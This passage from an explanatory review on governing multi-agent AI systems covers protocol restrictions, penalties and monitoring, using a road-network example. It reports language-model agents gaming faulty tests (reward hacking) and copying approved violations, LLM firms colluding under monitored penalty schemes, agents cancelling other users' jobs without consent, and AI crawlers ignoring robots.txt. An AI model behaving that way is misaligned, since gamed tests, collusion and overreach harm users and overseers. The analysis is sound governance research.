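The paper concludes that the protocol determines the outcome and the model's capability does not. The claim about the protocol has good support for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The claim about capability is doubtful, since deadlock rates under the same default protocol ranged from 25% to 90% across models. The experiment stated its rules in the prompt but did not enforce them. That was enough here, where an agent has little to gain from breaking a rule that also keeps it from starving.

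### Electronic institutions

Agents with different owners may have stronger reasons to break a rule, and nobody can inspect the inner workings of them all. Researchers on electronic institutions addressed this by putting the rules in software that the agents interact through. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), which builds on this tradition, designers specified the roles, rules and permitted interactions in a tool called ISLANDER. A second program, AMELI, handled the agents' interactions at runtime and sanctioned violations.

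In an electronic auction, for example, an agent might enter as a buyer or seller. Buyers could bid only while an item was open, and only above the current price. The software would need information about an agent's role and the stage of the auction, but not about how the agent chose its bid. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws, by contrast, depended on each programmer building a robot that obeyed them.

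Some of these rules define actions instead of forbidding them. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes institutional "counts-as" rules, which give an ordinary event a social meaning. For example, a message might count as a bid only if it arrives before the auction closes. An agent can still send a late message, but it has no effect, so there is nothing to punish.

### Separate agents compared with one coordinator

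*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports the broadest test of such rules on current models. It compares giving each user a separate agent with having a single coordinator serve all the users. The experiments covered 77 scenarios in four environments. They used Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 sol and terra, and Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every environment.

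In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget for running AI jobs. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need nearly three times the available budget. One says her results will decide a product launch on Monday, and another says Friday would be fine. In the second environment, four developers each want a fix merged before a software release, but they don't have enough testing time for all four.

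The third environment is a fully booked clinic, where an urgent patient can get an appointment only if an agent gives them a routine patient's slot and rebooks that patient. In the fourth, personal assistants arrange a group meal or trip, and they succeed if the final order respects one user's particular request.

The table shows the average results for the two Claude models, with the separate agents able to message one another.

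| Environment and measure | Coordinator: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 | Separate agents: Opus 5 / Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute budget: value of finished jobs, as a share of the maximum | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Merge queue: value of merged changes, as a share of the maximum | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |
| Personal assistants: request respected | 88% / 75% | 44% / 37% |

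These gaps are not all Braess-like losses. The compute budget and merge queue scores add up value across users, using weights the researchers chose. A coordinator can raise the total by dropping one user's jobs, which leaves that user worse off. Part of the coordinator's advantage also comes from seeing every request from the start.

### Matching the restriction to the failure

The personal assistants failed mainly because they placed orders without reading their messages. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner budget, and one who has coeliac disease asks the group not to buy a special gluten-free meal because two cheap side dishes will do. Across all the scenarios, the agent that placed the order had been sent such a request in at least 94% of cases. But new messages reached an agent only on its next turn, so it could see the request when it ordered in only 47–67% of cases,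 depending on the model. Agents that could see the request were much more likely to respect it.

Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with various changes. The table shows how many then succeeded.

| Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Checkout blocked while messages are unread | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same block, plus notes and sign-off on each person's items | 78.9% | 72.0% |

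Many failures disappear on a plain rerun because the agents' behaviour varies by chance. Blocking checkout while messages were unread rescued more episodes than a plain rerun did, by about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. Giving a lead sole control of checkout is stricter in one sense, since no other agent can check out, but it had no noticeable effect because the lead could still check out before reading its messages.

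Written rules helped less reliably. Paliskara and colleagues added rules to the agents' instructions, including a ban on checking out before everyone had something in the order and on changing another person's items without permission. In new episodes, success rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well below the success rate with the coordinator. More than 90% of the harmful edits to another person's items still came before that person's agent had sent any message.

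An agent that wanted to delay an order could exploit the block on unread messages by sending messages until the deadline passed. These tests did not cover that possibility.

In the compute-budget environment, the problem was that too few agents acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Restricting what an inactive agent may do is unlikely to help. Teams did better with a lead that had no jobs of its own and was instructed to use the budget where it would do the most good. Every version of this arrangement beat the leaderless team at every group size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

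In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others the lead gave advice while every agent kept full control. Both kinds worked, so the gain does not depend on restricting who can change jobs. With an added instruction to rank jobs strictly by value, groups of four and eight beat the coordinator. That comparison is not quite fair, because the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone. The Sonnet 5 results are also less certain, because technical errors removed more than half of the four-user episodes from most of these tests.

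Any agent could cancel or shrink another user's jobs, and the GPT and Qwen agents did so without consent about four to seven times per episode. Users would presumably object, but episodes with such interference usually scored higher than others in the same scenario. A ban is an obvious restriction and would protect individual users, but it might lower the overall score.

The merge-queue environment already had a protocol rule requiring every change to pass its tests and then join a first-come queue. This rule kept untested code out of the release but did not put the most important changes first. The table shows the results in the hardest scenario, where the four changes needed 130 minutes of testing but only 105 were available.

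| Set-up | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Separate agents | 65% | 55% |
| With a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Agents told the release manager's priorities | 97% | 67% |
| Agents also told that the last change must drop out | 83% | 95% |
| A lead who drops the last change, with everyone told the priorities | 95% | 96% |

Adding a lead without guidance made things worse. Most of the improvement came from telling the agents what mattered most, which doesn't restrict them. The instruction to drop the last change resembles a restriction on one agent, and Sonnet 5 seemed to need it. The last three rows are based on only four or five episodes each, so the differences between them may not be reliable.

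The clinic is the only environment where removing an option from every agent clearly helped. Opus 5 agents that could not message one another succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for those that could. They could still pass on information through shared patient notes and a calendar. Removing messages also helped Qwen3.8-max slightly but made GPT-5.6-terra slightly worse. In the compute-budget environment, where agents had no shared notes, teams that could not message reached only 7% of the maximum with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

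Instructions produced the clinic's largest gains. Agents often recognized that a patient's case was urgent but offered a later date or general advice. Paliskara and colleagues told them to search that day's routine appointments before offering anything else, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% for Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of their coordinators, which did not receive these instructions. A booking system could enforce part of this by keeping an urgent call open until the agent had looked at that day's appointments, but the researchers did not test that.

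### What today's agent protocols constrain

The unread-message check ran on a server that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting agents to tools. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes MCP and other standards for agents. Google's Agent2Agent and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol cover messages between agents. Google's Agent Payment Protocol uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for agents' purchases.

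These standards specify how an agent finds a tool, what a message looks like and how a payment is authorised. As described in October 2025, none of them limits how many agents may use a resource at once or requires an agent to read its messages before it commits. A signed mandate can protect one user from an agent that spends without permission, but it doesn't stop a thousand agents with valid mandates from trying to buy from the same shop at once.

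The operator of a tool can add such limits without changing the MCP standard. In the personal-assistant experiment, the agent sent an ordinary checkout request and the server refused it. In the compute-budget environment, agents also used an MCP tool, and the operator could let either every agent or only the lead agent change jobs. MCP works equally well with either rule, so a system's use of MCP doesn't show whether it guards against collective losses.

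*MPAC* (2026) proposes a protocol for agents with different principals that includes a procedure for conflicts. In a demonstration, two Claude agents wanted to change the same program, one to fix a security flaw and the other to tidy the code. Under the protocol, each agent stated its position, and both agreed that the security fix should go first. This shows that the procedure can work, but the case was easy because neither agent had a strong reason to insist on going first.

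### How a marketplace's interface changes the outcome

What a shared interface shows agents, and when, also affects the group. Bansal and colleagues built a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered meals from restaurants' agents. The interface allowed five actions: searching, sending a message, proposing an order, paying and receiving messages. Only the customers' agents could search, so the restaurants' agents could not look for customers.

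A meal that met all of a customer's requirements was worth twice its average price to them, and any other meal was worth nothing. If the average price was $20, a customer who paid $18 would gain $22 from the right meal and lose $18 on the wrong one. Consumer welfare was the sum of these gains and losses. It left out the restaurants' gains and losses, so a price cut would count as an improvement even though the restaurant lost what the customer gained.

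Showing the agents more restaurants made customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants no matter how many they saw. When the interface supplied the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result.

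Showing everyone fewer search results helped because each agent chose worse from a longer list, and would probably have done so alone. This differs from closing the bridge, since the customers wanted different meals and mostly did not get in one another's way. Newer models may handle long lists better, which would make a short list needlessly restrictive.

The order in which offers arrived had a stronger effect. Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it 60–100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. This gave fast restaurants a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slow ones. A restaurant would then gain more from replying faster than from improving its food or lowering its prices, and if all restaurants invested in speed, customers would benefit little.

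The interface could remove this advantage by holding proposals for a few seconds and delivering them together, much as a batch auction does with orders. Bansal and colleagues did not test this, but one of their results suggests it might work. When three identical restaurants appeared in the same search results, the strongest models chose each about equally often.

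## Enforcement and the incentive to defect

When a server holds back offers or refuses a booking, the rule binds every agent automatically. Many restrictions are not enforced this way, so an agent can gain by breaking or avoiding a rule that others keep, even though the rule benefits everyone, itself included. Doing so for one's own gain is called defection.

### What a rule-breaker gains

Suppose the 18 travellers agree to stay off the bridge, so that each pays 300, but no barrier stops them from crossing. If k of them cross anyway and the rest split evenly between the old routes, each rule-breaker pays 180 + 10k and each of the others pays 300 + 5k. If k is even, the next traveller to cross saves 110 − 5k.

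| Already crossing | Each rule-breaker pays | Each other traveller pays | Next traveller saves by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 | 110 |
| 2 | 200 | 310 | 100 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 | 80 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 | 50 |
| 16 | 340 | 380 | 30 |

The saving from breaking the rule shrinks as more travellers cross, but it never disappears. When 12 cross, they do no better than they would under full compliance, but if only one of them went back to keeping the rule, that traveller would pay 360. The six who keep the rule already pay 360, the same as they would with no rule.

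### How large a penalty has to be

If the operator detects each violation with probability p, a fine must be at least 110/p to cancel what the first rule-breaker saves. A fine of 110 is enough if the operator catches every violation, but it must be 220 if the operator catches half of them and 1,100 if it catches one in ten. *Institutional AI* gives the same condition for firms that might collude: the chance of a penalty times its size must be at least the extra profit from colluding.

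A penalty half the required size provides much less than half the benefit. The next table shows where the 18 travellers end up if they respond only to expected costs and the fines go to someone outside the group.

| Expected penalty | Travellers crossing | Rule-breaker's cost, with penalty | Other travellers' cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 360 | – |
| 35 | 16 | 375 | 380 |
| 55 | 12 | 355 | 360 |
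| 85 | 6 | 325 | 330 |
| Above 110 | 0 | – | 300 |

With an expected penalty of 35, everyone is worse off than with no rule, because nearly all of them still cross and now also pay fines. A penalty of 55 returns the cost to roughly its original 360. Most of the benefit comes as the penalty rises from 55 to 110, so weak enforcement can make a good rule look useless, as can a ban that is too narrow.

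### When only some developers restrict their agents

Developers could build the ban into their agents as an alternative to fines. If only some developers do, all the unrestricted agents will cross, because crossing always saves at least 30. With 12 restricted agents and six unrestricted ones, the restricted agents pay 330 and the others 240. Both groups pay less than the 360 they would pay without any ban, but the unrestricted agents save four times as much.

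With only six restricted agents, those six each have a travel time of 360 and gain nothing. With four, the travel time is 370, so their developers have made their own customers worse off. A partial ban helps the agents it binds only if it covers more than a third of the travellers. Even then, the unrestricted agents make faster trips, so customers comparing products would favour the developers that refused to join, although those developers' agents are fast only because the others stay off the bridge.

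A developer with many agents on the same network gains less per agent from lifting the ban, because some of the extra delay falls on its own customers. If everyone else complies, a developer with one agent saves 110 by letting it cross. A developer with six agents would let them all cross and save 60 on each. A developer with 12 would let six cross and save an average of 15 across all 12. A few large developers may therefore find a common restriction easier to keep than many small ones would.

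### Rules that need no policing

Penalties are unnecessary if agents have no reason to break the rule. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) looked for such rules in a model where two agents judge each action by its worst possible result. A social law in this model bans some actions and guarantees each agent a payoff chosen by the designer. The law is stable if, as long as the other agent obeys, no banned action has a better worst case than the permitted ones. Permitted actions must also all have the same worst-case payoff, since agents would otherwise ignore the inferior ones.

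A law that permits several actions can be stable even when no law prescribing a single action would be. In Tennenholtz's example, two investors can each choose A, B, C or D, and both earn 1 if they keep to A and B. Choosing D earns more than 1 against A but does badly against B, while C earns more than 1 against B but does badly against A. If the designer tells the first investor which of A and B to choose, the second can therefore gain by choosing D or C. If the law only bans C and D, the second investor cannot know whether the first will choose A or B, so both banned options are risky and obeying is the safe choice.

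An agent that cares about its average payoff might still take the gamble. Some games have no stable law. Deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, although the search is fast when one agent has far fewer possible actions than the other.

By this test, a ban on the bridge isn't stable for the 18 travellers. If the other 17 obey, a traveller who crosses has a cost of exactly 190, however the others split between the old routes. Staying on an old route could cost up to 390 if everyone chose the same one. Crossing has a lower cost and is less risky, so the ban needs enforcement.

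### Agents that punish other agents

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1996), in *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems*, considered having some of the agents enforce the rules. They imagine a warehouse where robots from different designers must return every tool to its place. A new designer saves time by building a robot that leaves tools lying around. The warehouse's own designer cannot reprogram that robot, but can program some of the others to punish any robot that breaks the rule. If enough robots are programmed this way and everyone knows it, a designer gains nothing by breaking the rule, so the punishers never have to act.

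Deterring violations can require many punishers. In one example, agents meet in random pairs, and two agents that keep the rule earn 2 each. A violator earns 10 against an ordinary law-abiding agent and at most −5 against a punisher. Compared with keeping the rule, it therefore gains 8 when it meets an ordinary agent and loses at least 7 when it meets a punisher. For the threat to work, the ratio of punishers to ordinary agents must exceed 8 to 7, so a designer who controls 150 agents needs more than 80 punishers. If the violator lost 70 instead of 7 at each punishment, 16 would be enough.

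The share of punishers needed to enforce a rule also depends on how tempting the rule is to break. Brafman and Tennenholtz describe a variant in which different rules give agents the same average payoff, but one is more tempting to break than the others. By their formula, more than two thirds of the designer's agents must be punishers under that rule, but only a little over a third under the others.

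On the road network, travellers can punish a rule-breaker only by crossing the bridge themselves. If all 18 crossed every day after a single violation, the rule-breaker would save 110 on the first day and lose 60 on each later day, so the threat would deter anyone planning at least three trips. But the 17 others would also lose 60 a day, and one agent's mistake could trigger the punishment. The student groups that could see everyone's choices in Gisches and Rapoport's experiment had this option, but they still ended up on the harmful links.

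### What monitoring costs

Punishment depends on someone noticing the violation. Brafman and Tennenholtz point out that agents able to detect violations are more complex and harder to program, which is a reason to keep their number small. Checking also costs money. The ban on the bridge saves each traveller 60 a day, so an operator that spent 60 on checking each trip would use up the whole benefit. If the operator raises the fine to 1,100, it needs to check only one trip in ten at random, which lowers the average cost to 6 a trip.

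An operator cannot keep raising the fine to make up for checking less, because no penalty can exceed what the violator has at stake. If the worst penalty is losing an account that costs 50 to replace, a principal can treat it as a fee of 50, which won't deter a violation that gains 110 even if the operator catches every one.

Wrongful fines also limit what enforcement can achieve. Suppose the operator wrongly fines a share e of the travellers who obey the rule. Breaking the rule then raises the chance of a fine by only p − e, so the fine must be at least 110/(p − e). If the operator catches 10% of violations and wrongly fines 1% of travellers who obey the rule, the fine must be at least about 1,222, and wrongful fines cost each of those who obey about 12 a day on average. If it wrongly fines 5%, the fine must be at least 2,200 and the average cost rises to 110 a day, nearly twice what the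 ban saves.

### Written rules and penalties in a simulated market

*Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, tested written rules and penalties on language-model agents. Two firms, each run by a model, sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make in every round. They could keep notes and see past prices, output and profits, but could not message each other. In an earlier experiment of this kind, the firms had often divided the market, with each specialising in one product. With less competition for each product, firms can charge buyers more.

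The firms used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash, either with the same model on both sides or in mixed pairs. These six combinations played under three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each:

- **No rule.** The firms received only the instruction to maximise long-run profit.
- **Written prohibition.** The prompt also banned coordinating output, dividing the market and holding back production to raise prices. It added that someone might monitor the firms' decisions, but nothing happened to a firm that broke the rules.
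- **Monitored rules with penalties.** A program checked the market record for signs of collusion, such as specialisation, one firm dominating a product, or both firms changing output together. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm for a fixed period. Firms could earn their way back by competing normally for a few rounds.

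The researchers scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and market concentration exceeded their levels in the competitive equilibrium. A score of 4 counted as severe collusion.

| | No rule | Written prohibition | Monitored rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Score of 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
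| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The penalties lowered the average score in all six combinations. The written prohibition did not reliably improve the score, lowering it from 3.20 to 2.40 for a pair of Grok firms but raising it from 2.93 to 3.60 for a pair of GPT-5 Mini firms.

The threat of penalties alone was not enough. In Brafman and Tennenholtz's theory, fully rational agents never trigger the punishment, but here the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. The first penalty took effect around the fifth round on average. These models seem to have learned from being fined, so an operator should expect to impose penalties regularly and plan for the mistakes that come with them.

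The experiment tested rules enforced by penalties. The program left each firm's chosen output unchanged except during the 12 suspensions, when it set output to zero. The experiment does not show whether a hard block, such as a limit on how far a firm could specialise, would have worked better or worse.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalties. In every round, firms under the monitored rules received a notice with their current status and advice to spread their output across both products, while firms under the written prohibition received none. A version with the notices but no fines would separate the two effects.

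The outcome measure is also open to doubt, because the collusion score used the same two quantities that the program penalised, specialisation and concentration. A firm could therefore improve its score by making some of each product while still holding back total output to keep prices high. Profits fell by 16%, which suggests more competition, but the fines may account for part of the fall.

The rule in the market experiment protected buyers at the firms' expense, so both firms would have preferred to be without it. Travellers who would rather see the bridge closed have more reason than those firms to accept monitoring and report violations. A rule that benefits the agents it binds may therefore be easier to enforce than the one in the market experiment.

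### How often AI crawlers obey robots.txt

The robots.txt file is a large-scale example of a written rule with no penalty attached. A website can publish one to list which automated visitors may open which pages, but a crawler that ignores it can still download the pages.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt file on a busy university website and recorded how crawlers responded. In early 2025, they set three increasingly strict rules for two weeks each: wait 30 seconds between requests, open only one section of the site, and open nothing except robots.txt. Search engines such as Google were exempt from the two stricter rules. Averaged over the types of crawler, the share of requests that complied fell from 62% under the first rule to 31% and 26% under the next two. Compliance varied widely among individual AI crawlers.

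| Crawler | Wait 30 seconds | One section only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot (Apple) | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | 40% | 0% | 3% |

The overall decline fits the idea that crawlers comply less when they lose more by complying, since a delay only slows a crawler down while a ban blocks the pages it was sent to collect. But some crawlers already waited 30 seconds between requests before the rule existed, which inflates measured compliance with the mildest rule. Not every violation was deliberate, either. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers never opened the file during the two stricter tests, and some offending requests may have come from other programs using a well-known crawler's name.

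Companies that monitor web traffic report very different figures for how often bots ignore robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13% of requests from AI bots ignored it in the second quarter of 2025, about four times the earlier share. Digiday gives TollBit's figure for the last quarter of that year as 30%. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, reports that bots follow the rules 98.5% of the time, but this figure includes all bots, not only those of AI companies. Both companies have a commercial interest in the figures, since TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access and Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files.

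Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a violation. A chatbot may open a web page to answer a person's question. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI and Perplexity say that robots.txt may not apply to such visits because a person requested them, while Anthropic says that all its bots respect the file. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation. By that standard, about 15% of the AI agents that fetch pages for users reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. ChatGPT-User did so on nearly half of the sites that had named it in their robots.txt files.

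These agents have a strong incentive to defect. A chatbot that skips a forbidden page may give a worse answer than a rival that reads it, and the user will probably not know why. A low violation count does not necessarily show that an agent respects bans, because it can only violate bans that sites have imposed on it. Only 9% of European sites in TollBit's data banned Anthropic's page-fetching agent, so it had few bans to violate.

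Some websites are now adding enforcement. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, announced that from September 15, 2026, it would by default block AI training crawlers and page-fetching agents from pages with advertising on domains new to its service. This is a hard block, at least for bots it can identify. Cloudflare also withdraws trusted status from bots that abuse its signals about how they may use content. The threat of losing access to so many sites at once could deter an operator even if Cloudflare catches only a small share of violations.

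### How rule-breaking spreads

Violations on the bridge may be partly self-limiting, because each rule-breaker reduces the next traveller's saving from crossing, which falls from 110 towards 30. But agents may also copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

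Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade agents to work around the test and asked them to report the problem if they could not finish the task honestly. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke this rule. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could read a record of its teammates' earlier work. Of the agents that had seen a violation accepted by the system, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

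In the first round, when the record was still empty and agents had no one to copy, 33% of team members broke the rule. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code if it passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone who received the same sentence, 30 broke the rule, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who did not receive it. A rule can therefore fail because agents know that the system rewards the behaviour it forbids.

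Agents still copied violations that had been caught. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied a violation labelled as accepted, and 68% still copied it when a note added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the offender. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 violations, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record broke the rule anyway. Vaid suggests that acceptance may act as permission, and that the record also shows agents a method that works. The second explanation would account for agents copying even rejected violations.

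Warnings from honest teammates helped most when the system had not yet approved the violation. After a warning, 20% of agents broke the rule when the violation had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Repeating the warning also helped. With one violator in the record, 61 of 80 agents broke the rule after no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always broke the rule. Every agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. When the honest agents planted in the network stayed silent, the share of agents breaking the rule rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When they posted warnings, it ended at 12%. Agents with at least one rule-breaking neighbour broke the rule 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. In these networks, however, the habit did not carry over to a new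 problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The results varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted violation. This may not hold for Claude models in general, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied violations far more often than GPT-5.5.

The agents in these experiments did not compete for a shared resource. One agent's violation did not make the others worse off, so the study measures copying rather than the incentive to defect. With a shared resource, the two could reinforce each other, because a visible violation would both give other agents an example to copy and put those that comply at a greater disadvantage. A penalty calculated only from the gain of 110 might then be too small. Most of the experiments also started with a violation that Vaid had planted, and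 all used the same kind of task.

An operator that publishes violations to deter others may also teach agents how to commit them. The notices in the market experiment at least partly avoided this problem because they showed each firm's regulatory status without explaining how it had colluded. Vaid recommends that systems run hidden tests before accepting work and ensure warnings reach the team before a violation is approved. Removing rejected violations from the shared record might also help, but Vaid has not tested this.

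## What restrictions cost users, and when prices do better

Closing the bridge saves each of the 18 travellers 60 units of time on an ordinary day, but it also stops the one who is rushing to a hospital, because a barrier blocks everyone regardless of urgency. If that traveller alone crossed, they would save 110 units and delay nine other people by 10 each, so the exception would reduce total travel time even if everyone's time were valued equally.

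Conditions can also change after someone sets the rule. Suppose an accident blocks the wide stretch on the route through A. With the bridge closed, all 18 must travel through B, and each trip takes 390. With the bridge open, each takes 360, so the closure adds 30 to everyone's trip that day.

Rules for AI agents have the same weakness. A limit of 100 database queries an hour may suit almost every user but stop one whose agent has to trace a contaminated batch of medicine through 3,000 records.

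### Most closures do harm

Harmful options like the bridge can be rare in a network. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* modelled drivers going from Harvard Square to Boston Common, each taking the quickest route. In the model, driving a road takes 20% longer at full capacity than when it is empty, and more than twice as long at 20% over capacity. With 10,000 vehicles an hour, drivers spent 30% more time travelling than they would have under the best possible plan.

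The researchers then closed each road segment in turn and recalculated the equilibrium. They did the same for one trip in London and one in New York.

| City | Road segments | Segments whose closure speeds up traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 246 | 6 |
| London | 217 | 7 |
| New York | 319 | 12 |

In Boston, closing any one of six street segments, about one in 40, made the trip faster, but closing most of the others made it slower. The six include parts of Charles and Main streets, according to Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel*. The model counts only drivers making one particular trip, so it ignores people who use those streets to go elsewhere, and a different trip could produce a different list. The researchers also chose the traffic level at which selfish routing in Boston wasted the most time. Restricting an option without a specific reason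 to suspect it will therefore probably do harm.

### Restricting no more than needed

A well-chosen restriction can still ban more than it has to. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) studied how to choose among social laws that all pass Shoham and Tennenholtz's test of usefulness. They call a law minimal if no other useful law bans only part of what it bans.

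Their main example has robots moving between stations on a ring. At each step, a robot can move forwards, move backwards or stay put, and two robots collide if they reach the same station. One useful law requires every robot to move forwards at every step. A looser law always allows forward moves, but lets a robot stay put only if the station directly behind is empty, and move backwards only if the two stations behind are empty. This law is minimal, because permitting anything more would allow a collision unless the designer banned something else.

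The looser law has its own drawback, since each robot has to see what is behind it and distinguish three situations, while a robot under the stricter law needs no sensors. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz call one law simpler than another if it merges situations that the other treats differently. They compare this to driving at night with unreliable headlamps, when a flat ban on overtaking may be safer than a rule that depends on seeing oncoming cars.

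On the ring, no law can be both simple and minimal. A designer can replace any law that has several cases with a simpler one that tells the robots always to move forwards. A law with one case must allow the same moves everywhere. If it allows two or more, robots can collide. If it allows only one, the designer could safely permit another whenever the nearby stations are empty, so the law bans more than it needs to. However, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also prove that one traffic law for robots on a grid is both simple and minimal.

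The same choice arises with language-model agents. The rule "Never delete anything in the shared folder" is simple. "Delete only files that no other agent has opened this week" leaves more freedom, but it fails if the agent's record of the other agents' activity is out of date. It is also NP-hard to decide whether a law can safely permit even one more action in one situation.

Which law is minimal depends on the goals the designer specifies. If the only goal is that every traveller can reach the destination, the minimal law for the bridge network forbids nothing.

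It is also unclear how to measure the size of a restriction. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge, in *Conservative Social Laws*, argue that people accept a law more readily if it changes little, and look for the law that achieves its purpose with the least change. Counting the actions a law forbids, the obvious measure, can mislead. In their example, an administrator lends a laptop to a director or to one of three teachers, who can pass it among themselves. Forbidding the administrator to hand it to one particular teacher removes an action but makes no difference to anyone who cares only whether the director or the teachers have the laptop. The share of the action range that a SOAR restriction removes has a similar flaw, because it does not reflect how much users needed those actions.

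### Strict rules in a simulated economy

A simulation from April 2026 seems to show that strict rules can greatly reduce welfare without reducing harm. Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated small economies of honest, opportunistic and deceptive agents. Under strict governance, the agents faced a 10% tax, random audits, reputations that faded over time, and a "circuit breaker" that froze any agent whose recent dealings looked too harmful. Total welfare was 108.5, which is 40.2% lower than the 181.4 in an economy without these rules. The average estimated chance that an accepted deal was harmful was 0.300 in both.

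But the two economies differed in more than their rules. The strict one had seven agents, including an openly hostile one, while the ungoverned one had five. Harmful deals also did more damage in the strict economy. The 40.2% therefore does not measure the effect of the rules.

Aiersilan and Savitt also ran more informative tests that changed one rule at a time within the strict economy. The table shows the results of changing the level of harm at which the circuit breaker froze an agent.

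| Freeze agents above | Harm | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.335 | 38.2 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 108.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 143.9 |
| 0.65 or 0.80 | 0.327 | 147.0 |

Compared with the loosest settings, a threshold of 0.35 reduced harm by about 8% and welfare by 26%. An operator might accept that trade-off if the harm were serious enough. The strictest threshold was worse on both measures.

Taxes and audits did not reduce harm at any level. As the charge for causing harm rose, welfare fell from 262 to −67. Harm stayed at 0.3150 because the agents followed fixed scripts, so the charge could lower their payoffs but not change what they did. Part of the fall in welfare comes from the scoring, since without the charge the agents' payoffs left out the harm they did to others.

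A simulation with scripted agents can show a rule's direct effects, such as how much useful trade stops when the system freezes an agent. It cannot show whether taxes, fines or audits deter anyone, which is usually their purpose. The language-model firms in *Institutional AI*, by contrast, seem to have changed their behaviour after being fined. In a companion simulation, Aiersilan and Savitt combined the full charge with an adaptive standard for accepting deals. Harm was 34% lower and welfare much higher than with a fixed standard.

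### A toll on the bridge

A toll leaves the option open to anyone willing to pay for it. Suppose the operator charges a bridge toll that a typical traveller values as much as 105 units of time. The first two travellers to cross save 110 units each, so they pay. A third would save only 100, so he stays on an old route. Those two travel for 200 units and the other 16 for 310, which is the same result as under a quota of two crossings and gives the lowest possible average.

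A rotating quota gives the crossings to whoever's turn it is, while the toll gives them to the travellers who will pay most to save time. If two of the 18 have an urgent trip and value their time at twice the usual rate, saving 110 is worth 220 to each of them, so under the toll those two will cross, and the operator does not need to know who they are.

The same toll works when traffic changes. A traveller who crosses from A joins the second narrow stretch. If nine people are already using that stretch, crossing saves the traveller 110 but delays those nine by a total of 90. If ten are using it, the saving and the total delay are both 100. A toll of 105 therefore deters only the crossings that don't save time overall. The table shows the average travel time, excluding the toll.

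| Travellers | Free bridge | Bridge closed | Two crossings allowed | Toll of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 260 | 240 | 200 |
| 18 | 360 | 300 | 297.8 | 297.8 |
| 36 | 409 to 420 | 390 | 398.9 | 390 |

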